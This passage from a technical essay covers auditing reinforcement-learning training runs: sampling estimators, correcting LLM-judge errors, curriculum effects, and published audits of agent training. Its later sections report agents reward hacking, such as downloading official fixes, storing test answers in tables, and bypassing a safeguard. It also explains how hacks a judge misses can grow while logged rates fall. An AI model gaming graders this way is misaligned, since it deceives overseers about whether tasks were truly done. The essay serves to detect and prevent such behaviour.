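The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, barely better than the 1.5 points for a plain random sample of 1,000. The extra sampling helps mainly in the top group, where the margin is 3 points instead of 5.

For a share of steps, the same weights apply to the steps in each episode:

$$
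\hat d(s) = \frac{\sum_i n_i(s)/\pi_i}{\sum_i L_i/\pi_i}
$$

Here π*ᵢ* is the probability that episode *i* was included in the sample, *n*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of training steps in episode *i* that occur in situation *s*, and *L*ᵢ is the episode's total number of training steps.

The method resembles how Pinterest estimates what share of its users' views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes daily samples that favour posts with many views and high scores from a risk model. The estimate divides by the probability of selection, so a poor risk model makes it less precise but doesn't bias it. A small constant in the weights gives posts with low risk scores some chance of selection. An auditor could use the same approach with training steps instead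 of views, and with a detector of stuck cars that needs little compute as the risk model.

Pinterest's method also works on a stream of data, so developers could use it during training to choose which episodes to keep. For each episode, the software draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1, calculates −log(*U*)/*w*, where *w* is the episode's sampling weight, and keeps the episodes with the lowest results. An episode with twice the weight gets a result half as large on average, so it is more likely to be kept. The software can delete an episode's frames as soon as episodes with lower results displace it. The weight can depend only on what is known when the episode ends, such as how often the agent has played the level so far.

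Reading several episodes on the same level adds less information than reading as many on different levels. In the middle group of the table, 200 episodes could come from 200 levels or from all ten attempts on 20 levels. If a fault lies in the level, the second sample is worth about 20 observations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a similar problem because it compares several reviews of the same scientific papers. It calculates margins of error by randomly resampling whole papers thousands of times, rather than individual comparisons. An auditor who samples by level should likewise resample whole levels.

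### Who labels the episodes?

Software can identify some situations directly from the simulator's variables. If the simulator records the type of each tile, for example, software can count exactly how often the car was on ice, as in the black-ice experiment. People or model judges have to label behaviour that no variable records, such as whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or took an unintended shortcut.

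Model judges often perform poorly on long inputs, so Dubois and colleagues advise splitting long transcripts into pieces. They also recommend asking the judge to cite the passage that supports each label and including an "other" category for cases the auditor didn't anticipate. An auditor who switches judge models needs to check accuracy again, because the new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

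That check needs human labels, including for episodes in which the judge found nothing, because otherwise the auditor can't tell how many cases the judge missed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a careful version for agents that use software tools. Three experts each labelled the same 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, so a difference in information could not explain any disagreement.

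A judge that gives the same answer repeatedly may still be wrong. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify 580 outputs of an agent writing a machine-learning paper. The judge was fairly consistent, giving 82% of the outputs the same research-activity label in all five runs. Only independent human labels could show whether the judge's labels are right.

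The judge gave the label "Hypothesising" to only two outputs and never used "Analysis design". The agent may have done little of either. But the judge could choose only one main label per output, so it could also have missed ideas that the agent developed while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

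Suppose human checks show that the judge flags 80% of the episodes in which the car gets stuck, and also flags 3% of those in which it doesn't. These are its sensitivity *r* and false-alarm rate *f*. If the true share of stuck episodes is θ, the share *p* that the judge flags is

$$
p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}
$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models as judges. For the 6% in the example, it gives

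$$
\theta = \frac{0.06-0.03}{0.80-0.03} \approx 3.9\%
$$

Out of 100,000 episodes, about 3,900 are stuck, and the judge flags 3,120 of them. It also flags 2,880 of the other 96,100, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

The corrected share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would be 5.1% if that rate were 2% instead of 3%, and 2.6% if it were 4%. Changing the sensitivity to 70% or 90% would have a smaller effect, giving 4.5% or 3.4%. False alarms matter even more for rarer problems. Dobi and colleagues note that if only 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

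Auditors therefore need many human labels of episodes without the problem. If the 3% is estimated from 500 such episodes and the 80% from 100 stuck ones, the 95% range for the corrected share is about 1.2% to 6.5%. About half of this uncertainty comes from the 1,000-episode sample and about half from the episodes used to check the judge.

The correction can give a negative number for a single group. On levels the agent played once, the judge flagged 2% of episodes, which is below its false-alarm rate. About six false alarms would be expected among 200 clean episodes, so four flags are compatible with no stuck cars. An auditor should keep the negative value when combining the groups, because replacing it with zero would raise the total.

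The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates everywhere. A judge tested on smooth late episodes could give many more false alarms on clumsy early ones, so the human labels should come from every phase and every group of levels. Dobi and colleagues draw their checks with the same probabilities as the main sample, so the measured error rates fit the mix they apply to.

The judge's error rates must also use the same unit as the count, whether that is steps or episodes. A judge with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per step and independent errors would still flag at least one step in 9.5% of clean 100-step episodes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, warns against mixing units in this way. In one of its tests the judge flagged nothing, but this put no limit on the true defect rate because the judge was known to miss most defects.

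When a judge flags problem episodes only slightly more often than clean ones, the formula divides by a number close to zero and becomes unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also examines an alternative, PPI++. PPI++ starts with the rate people found in the episodes they labelled, then adjusts it for the difference between the judge's rates in those episodes and in the full sample. Suppose people found stuck cars in 4.2% of 500 randomly chosen episodes. The judge flagged 6.4% of the same episodes but 6.0% of the full sample, so stuck cars were probably slightly more common in the 500 than in the full sample. If PPI++ gives this difference a weight of one half, the estimate is 4.2% − 0.5 × 0.4%, or 4.0%. PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge has little influence on the result.

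### Did the curriculum or the agent cause the shift?

An audit that finds a shift doesn't by itself explain it. The test below is a proposal for separating the two causes, not an established method. The auditor measures the same situation with two sets of levels and two players:

- The generator levels are a fresh random sample from the generator. The training levels are a sample from the log of one phase, with each level as likely to appear as it was in training.
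- The reference policy is a fixed player, such as the auditor's own driving program. The agent policy is a checkpoint from the same phase.

Three of the four combinations require new episodes. The fourth, the agent on its training levels, is already in the trajectory log. Rerunning a few of these logged episodes is still worthwhile, because if the new results differ from the log by more than chance would explain, the checkpoint, the simulator or the record of levels is probably wrong.

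The table applies the test to the earlier examples of the icy bridge and the hidden room. In both, the curriculum raises the relevant levels' share of episodes from 10% to 50%.

| Levels | Player | Share of steps on ice | Share of steps in the hidden room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Reference policy | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Training | Reference policy | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Generator | Agent | 2.1% | 10.7% |
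| Training | Agent | 12.5% | 37.5% |

For the hidden room, changing only the levels multiplies the share by about 5, and changing only the player multiplies it by about 54. Most of the shift therefore comes from the agent's skill at finding the room. For ice, the two changes matter about equally, with factors of 5 and 4.2.

The separate factors don't quite multiply to the total. For ice, 5 × 4.2 is 21, but the overall amplification is 25. This is because crashes shorten icy drives, which lowers the average length more when half of all roads are icy. The earlier split of 25 into two factors of five is correct only if the curriculum's effect is counted first. If the agent's behaviour is counted first, it accounts for a factor of 4.2 and the curriculum for 6. An auditor should report all four measurements instead of choosing one order.

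If the algorithm discards some steps, the auditor also has to compare the steps the agent played with the steps used in updates. Under robust PLR, for example, the auditor should not count newly drawn levels as training levels in the test.

Repeating the test for each phase gives a table of amplification ratios. This table is for the driving example, with the same reference policy throughout and every step in use.

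| Type, and unit of the count | Share in generator samples | Ratio while the agent can't reach the bridge | Ratio while it skids | Ratio after it masters ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy routes (episodes) | 10% | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Dry routes (episodes) | 90% | 1 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Wheels on ice (steps) | 0.5% | 0 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Sliding backwards off the bridge (steps) | None seen | No ratio; none seen | No ratio; 2.5% of steps | No ratio; none seen |

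In the first phase, the agent gets exactly as many icy routes as the generator makes but no practice on ice, so the table should include the unit. The last row has no ratios, but it is needed to show a situation that takes up one in 40 training steps in the second phase.

### Tools for searching large sets of trajectories

Most current auditing tools are for transcripts of language-model agents. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute built Inspect Scout, open-source software that runs checks, called scanners, over many transcripts. A scanner can search for fixed patterns or use a language model. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can import logs from several other systems and compare scanner results with human labels. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* says the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel.

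Transect builds on Scout and puts labels, token use and recorded events on one timeline, with links back to the transcript. In the case that Pilditch and colleagues examined, the main agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents produced 89% of the 13 million tokens, so an auditor who read only the main agent's transcript would have missed most of the work. Pilditch and colleagues contrast Transect with Docent, a tool for exploring transcripts interactively with the help of a language model. Transect's settings are reusable, so an evaluator can apply the same labels and judges to many runs.

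*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents a tool that turns programming agents' trajectories into graphs of problem-solving phases. Users can search and filter large collections of trajectories, compare successful runs with failed ones, and open the individual steps behind a pattern.

Screening transcripts with a keyword search is much cheaper than having a model read them all, but it misses cases. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with terms such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that some agents worded their refusals differently. An auditor who screens this way should also sample the transcripts that the search didn't match. The auditor can sample matched and unmatched transcripts at different rates, then use each transcript's probability of being sampled to correct the estimate.

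These tools help less with an agent that sees images and moves a joystick. An auditor would usually write detectors that read the simulator's internal state, or run an image model on stored frames if the agent trained in a learned world model with no such state to inspect.

### What even a complete log can't show

A complete record of level draws can prove that a type of level never came up, which a sample of trajectories can't. Whether that gap matters depends on what the agent learned from other levels, and a log can't show how the agent would behave in a world it never played. The auditor therefore has to build the missing levels and test the agent on them.

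A log also can't show how an episode affected later versions of the policy. If the agent skids often in one phase and avoids bridges in the next, it may have learned to avoid them from the skids, or the reward may have favoured another route all along. The two-by-two test can't settle this because it freezes the agent at one checkpoint, and an earlier curriculum may have shaped the behaviour that the test attributes to the agent.

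The direct way to find out how particular episodes affected an agent is to train it again without them and compare the results. One new run is not enough, because runs can also differ by chance. Training in *Action Forcing* was not exactly repeatable after the first step, even with the same seed. Each version of the model took roughly 850 GPU-hours, so three runs with the episodes and three without would take about 5,100 GPU-hours and would test only one set of episodes.

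## What have audits of real training runs found?

The fullest public records of trajectory audits cover language-model agents that write software, analyse data or do office work in environments built from ordinary code rather than in learned world models. Much of what they show also applies to learned world models, because in both cases the curriculum determines how often a faulty level comes up, and a fault affects training only if the agent encounters it. The tools for finding and fixing faults apply less well. An auditor can search a text agent's transcript for a suspicious command, and a programmer can repair the environment that allowed it. If a world model lets a simulated car pass through a barrier, there is no line of code to correct, so its developers would have to retrain it or keep the agent away from the barrier.

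Each level in these runs is a task with instructions, a sandbox (an isolated computer on which the agent works) and a grader (a program or model that scores the result). The audits looked mainly for reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a fault in the sandbox or grader instead of doing the task. For example, an agent that has to fix a program might find a copy of the official fix and submit that.

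### 305 fixes during one training run

*Avalon-M1* describes how the company General Reasoning trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model leads and can hire up to eight others as specialists, and all of them learn from a shared reward. The 147 environments range from software and trading to games and health care.

The developers used prioritized level replay (PLR) to choose the tasks within each environment, in addition to the curricula for time limits and environments described earlier. The model attempted each task 16 times per visit, and the task's score measured how far the 16 rewards lay from their average. The developers used this measure because they trained no value function and so couldn't score tasks by value loss. The latest visit counted for 80% of the score.

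This kind of score can't distinguish skill from cheating. If an exploit works in half the attempts and honest work always fails, the task scores as high as one that the model honestly solves half the time. In this run, though, PLR could only affect environments with few tasks, because the sampler drew every new task in an environment before repeating any. The run had 200 updates of at least 200 tasks each, or at least 40,000 visits, but only 30,509 distinct tasks, so at least 9,491 visits were repeats.

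Every one to three days, the developers extracted the tool results, rewards and errors from 10,000 to 100,000 attempts, and then ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What the developers looked for |
|---|---|
| Rules that must always hold | Attempts with more than one final result, results accepted after the end, rewards that are not finite numbers |
| Health | The share of attempts lost to software errors |
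| Signatures | Known warning signs in commands and outputs, such as access to the grader's files |
| Scores | Large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, and the three best attempts in each environment |

For the best attempts, they rebuilt the submitted work from the log and examined what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run, they made 305 fixes in 114 repositories of environment code. The table shows how many environments needed a fix for each main kind of fault. An environment can be counted in several rows.

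| Fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer | 60 |
| Software failures ended attempts early | 49 |
| The grader or the task was wrong | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Existing software did work that the agent was supposed to do | 15 |
| The agent could recover a solution from the sandbox or the internet | 14 |
| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
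| The submission was a table of stored answers | 2 |

Many of these faults can distort learning even though they are not hacks. If a grader crashes and returns zero, the algorithm treats the zero as a real failure. *Avalon-M1* warns that these zeros depend on what the agent did, so they are not random noise. For example, if long programs crash the grader more often, the agent will learn to write short ones.

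The counts do not show how common hacking was in training. A leak counts once whether it affected ten attempts or 10,000, and two of the four checks looked at warning signs and top scores rather than a random sample.

### Faults that appeared only when the agent acted

In one group of environments, the agent had to write a program from scratch, and a safeguard was meant to stop it from handing the work to existing software. The developers found a submission that did so anyway, and realized the safeguard had never worked.

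Some faults were also visible in the scores. In an environment where the agent had to build an interpreter, 53 of 225 attempts got exactly the same score. A program that reported an error for every input earned that score, which was 75% of the best honest result.

In another environment, the agent stored the expected outputs of the practice tests in a table instead of building a working compiler. The developers had anticipated this and graded submissions on altered copies of the tests, but the table still matched all 518 of them. The agent's submission scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. After the developers altered the tests more thoroughly, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

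In a cricket-betting environment, an agent's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with the 57.5% that market prices implied. The agent may have remembered some match results from its earlier training on text, which could explain the difference. Inspecting the environment alone couldn't reveal this kind of leak, because an agent without those memories would have no advantage there.

When developers closed one route to the answer, the agent often found another. The developers of one software environment removed later versions of the code because those versions contained the official repairs. An audit after that change found that the agent had downloaded the repair from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, while the others earned 0.05. If all 66 had been attempts at the same task, the downloads would have scored 0.34 above the overall average of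 0.24 and the other attempts 0.19 below it, so training would have pushed the model towards downloading.

### An agent that looks for exploits before training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained two language models, with programming making up 68% of the tasks. Xiaomi put more of its effort into screening tasks before training. It ran each programming task's tests repeatedly to check that the results were stable. A coding agent also attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent independently judged whether each solution was correct. If the auditing agent's verdict differed from the grader's, the task needed further review.

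Four attempts can easily miss a rare exploit. One that the agent uses in 5% of attempts has only a 19% chance of appearing at least once in four. In training, the agent attempts each task 16 times per visit, which raises the chance to 56%.

The developers therefore also used a "hack agent" to find exploits. They gave it examples from earlier experiments, repaired the environments it exploited and ran it again until it could no longer find an exploit in any environment. It found many exploits that they had not seen during training, so screening and trajectory audits can each find faults that the other misses.

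An agent's failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. Xiaomi later published a set of environments, and *Avalon-M1*, which used some of them, reports that the reference solution was still available inside the sandbox in 519 of 2,698 programming tasks, about a fifth. Outsiders rarely check a developer's environments, and here they found a serious leak. The published tasks may differ from those Xiaomi trained on, so this doesn't show that its own screening failed at the same rate.

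### What "under 2%" leaves out

During training, Xiaomi's developers regularly audited trajectories offline. A model also graded many programming attempts as they came in. When it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, it set the reward to zero. The developers report that the logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. Each update used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 attempts per update.

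That is encouraging, but the true share could be higher for several reasons:

- **Missed hacks.** The figure covers only confirmed cases. *MiMo-V2.6* does not give the grader's miss rate alongside it. If the grader caught half of all hacks and raised no false alarms, a logged share of 2% would mean a true share of 4%.
- **Attempts outside the grader's reach.** The online grader compared attempts only on programming tasks, and only when some of the 16 attempts had passed and others had failed. A separate method scored the tasks that the model usually solved.
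- **A narrow definition.** The grader zeroed attempts that used an outside answer. Other shortcuts, such as weakening a program's checks so that it passes more tests, counted as poor quality rather than as hacks.

The rate of confirmed hacks also depends on which attempts are in the denominator. If the 2% is a share of all attempts but only programming attempts could count as confirmed hacks, the rate among programming attempts is 2.9%. If the grader also examined only half of the programming attempts, the rate among those it examined is 5.9%.

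In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a mixture of programming, terminal and office tasks. In an early run, models copied exposed solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at one type of programming task, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure is a better guide to what the models were learning to repeat, because a successful hack is more likely to recur than a failed one.

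These tasks were hard, which helps explain the difference. In the initial screening, 83% of them had no success in eight attempts. When legitimate successes are rare, even an uncommon exploit can account for much of the reward.

### How a curriculum can favour tasks with an exploit

Zhang and colleagues use a curriculum that could make this worse. It puts tasks that the model has never solved in one buffer and those it has solved at least once in another. In an experiment on the same type of programming task, 2,559 tasks started in the unsolved buffer and 537 in the solved one. The unsolved buffer received 25% of the draws and the solved buffer 75%. An average solved task was therefore drawn

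$$
\frac{0.75/537}{0.25/2559} \approx 14
$$

times as often as an average unsolved one. The curriculum makes this move after any rewarded success, whether the model solved the task or copied the answer. One undetected hack can thus make a task 14 times as common in training.

Within the solved buffer, a task's weight depends on *p*, the success rate in its latest group of attempts:

$$
w = \exp\left(-\frac{(p-0.25)^2}{2\times 0.25^2}\right)
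$$

The weight is highest when the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, so a task that the model can't solve honestly but hacks a quarter of the time gets the maximum weight. If the developers then repair the leak, *p* falls to zero, but the task never returns to the unsolved buffer, and the formula still gives it 61% of the maximum weight.

Zhang and colleagues do not report that this happened. They had good reason to favour tasks with occasional successes. Their curriculum led to higher test scores than uniform sampling at every checkpoint after training began, although the final 3-point difference could be chance. The calculation shows why an auditor who finds a leak should also check what the curriculum did with the affected tasks.

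In the SimHack experiments, changing only the order of the training prompts shifted when reward hacking began. Across eight curricula, the predicted and actual onset had a correlation of 0.79. With so few curricula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the accuracy of such predictions remains uncertain. An audit of the prompts as a set would still give the same result for runs that differ only in prompt order.

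### Comparing the developers' safeguards

Two more reports describe similar safeguards. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model that IQuest Research trained to work through a computer's command line. The developers removed leaked solutions from the environments, blocked forbidden operations while the agent worked, and then audited the trajectories with fixed rules and model judges. When an operation is blocked, the agent receives a notice and can continue. The training data can therefore contain failed attempts to cheat followed by honest work, which would not be visible in any sample of the tasks.

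*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger run by the company Reflection, with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million of the hardest and most reliable. It went on removing tasks when new hacks appeared. The run averaged about 100 attempts per task, so a faulty task could have affected many attempts before its removal.

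The Beam developers also examined failures. One set of model judges checked whether tasks that no attempt had solved were hard or broken. An audit of only high scores would miss these broken tasks. A second set of judges checked whether successful attempts had exploited gaps in the tests.

| Run | Checks before training | Response to hacks found during training |
|---|---|---|
| *Avalon-M1* | Environment audits | Repair the environment |
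| *MiMo-V2.6* | Trial attempts and an exploit-seeking agent | Set the reward to zero; repair the environment |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Checks for leaks and for working tests | Exclude the trajectory; block the route |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight trial attempts on most types of task | Remove the leak; protect the tests |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Several rounds of model judges | Set the reward to zero; remove the task |

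These accounts come from the models' own developers, who decided what to count and what to publish. The developers agree that agents found faults that earlier checks had missed, and it seems unlikely that several of them would invent such an unflattering result. The rates are less trustworthy, and they can't show which developer had the better safeguards because they measure different things: one is 12.33% for one type of task in an early run, and another is under 2% for a whole final run.

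Model judges also made mistakes in these runs. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge had penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward on office tasks. Training became stable after they added stricter checks, shortened the attempts and gave malformed calls an immediate zero. The *Avalon-M1* developers had to fix model grader failures in 11 environments.

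### Acting on an audit changes the next training mix

Developers audit a run to correct it, but each correction changes what the agent learns next. Suppose the agent attempts a task 16 times. Six attempts solve it legitimately, two pass by using an exploit and eight fail. A judge detects only one of the two attempts that used an exploit. The table shows each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative advantage less likely.

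| Response to the detected exploit | Honest success | Detected exploit | Missed exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Exclude it from training | +0.53 | Not used | +0.53 | −0.47 |
| Set its reward to zero | +0.56 | −0.44 | +0.56 | −0.44 |

Both responses stop the model from learning the detected exploit, and setting the reward to zero also discourages it. But both lower the group's average reward, which more strongly reinforces honest work and any exploit the judge missed.

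Over many updates, this could make an audit look better while the problem gets worse. Suppose a model uses an exploit that the judge always catches in 20% of attempts and one that it always misses in 1%. The other 79% are honest. The caught exploit earns 0, the missed one earns 1 and honest work earns 0.3 on average. In a simple model of learning, each update multiplies a strategy's weight by

$$
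e^{0.1 \times \text{average reward}}
$$

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. After 66 updates, the shares have changed as follows:

| Strategy | At the start | After 66 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 79% | 43% |
| Exploit that the judge catches | 20% | 1.5% |
| Exploit that the judge misses | 1% | 55% |

The logged share of hacking would fall from 20% to 1.5% while the true share rose from 21% to 57%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the missed exploit earning more reward than honest work. The example isn't evidence that anything similar happened in Xiaomi's run, but it shows why a low share of confirmed hacks can't rule it out.

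Xiaomi's developers found some evidence against the worst case. They trained one model with the online grader and another without it, then audited the results separately. The model trained without the grader increasingly used workarounds, such as hiding errors and relaxing checks, to pass more tests, while the other tended to make smaller, more precise changes. However, the grader ranked attempts partly by these same qualities, so the comparison provides little evidence about exploits that the grader doesn't detect.

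Penalties can also change which tasks the curriculum picks. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task pass, eight of them through an exploit. Their rewards are equal, so under the scoring rule in *Avalon-M1* the task gets a score of zero and the algorithm drops the group. If a judge detects the eight hacks and sets their rewards to zero, the rewards are as spread out as they can be. The task then gets a high score, its attempts are used in the update, and the curriculum is more likely to pick it again.

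Unlike penalising attempts, repairing the environment stops even hacks that no judge would have noticed. But it can also block honest work. The *Avalon-M1* developers had to correct false alarms or hidden results in 23 environments. After a repair, the same task identifier also refers to two different levels, the original and the repaired one. An auditor who pools the attempts will average the two, and a PLR score from before the repair may describe an exploit that no longer works.

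Removing a task avoids that confusion but changes the mix of subjects. If hacks are easier to detect in programming than in mathematics, programming tasks will disappear faster. The remaining tasks will include any whose exploits the judges can't detect. To see whether such exploits are spreading, developers need people or judges with no influence on the reward to check a random sample of unflagged attempts.
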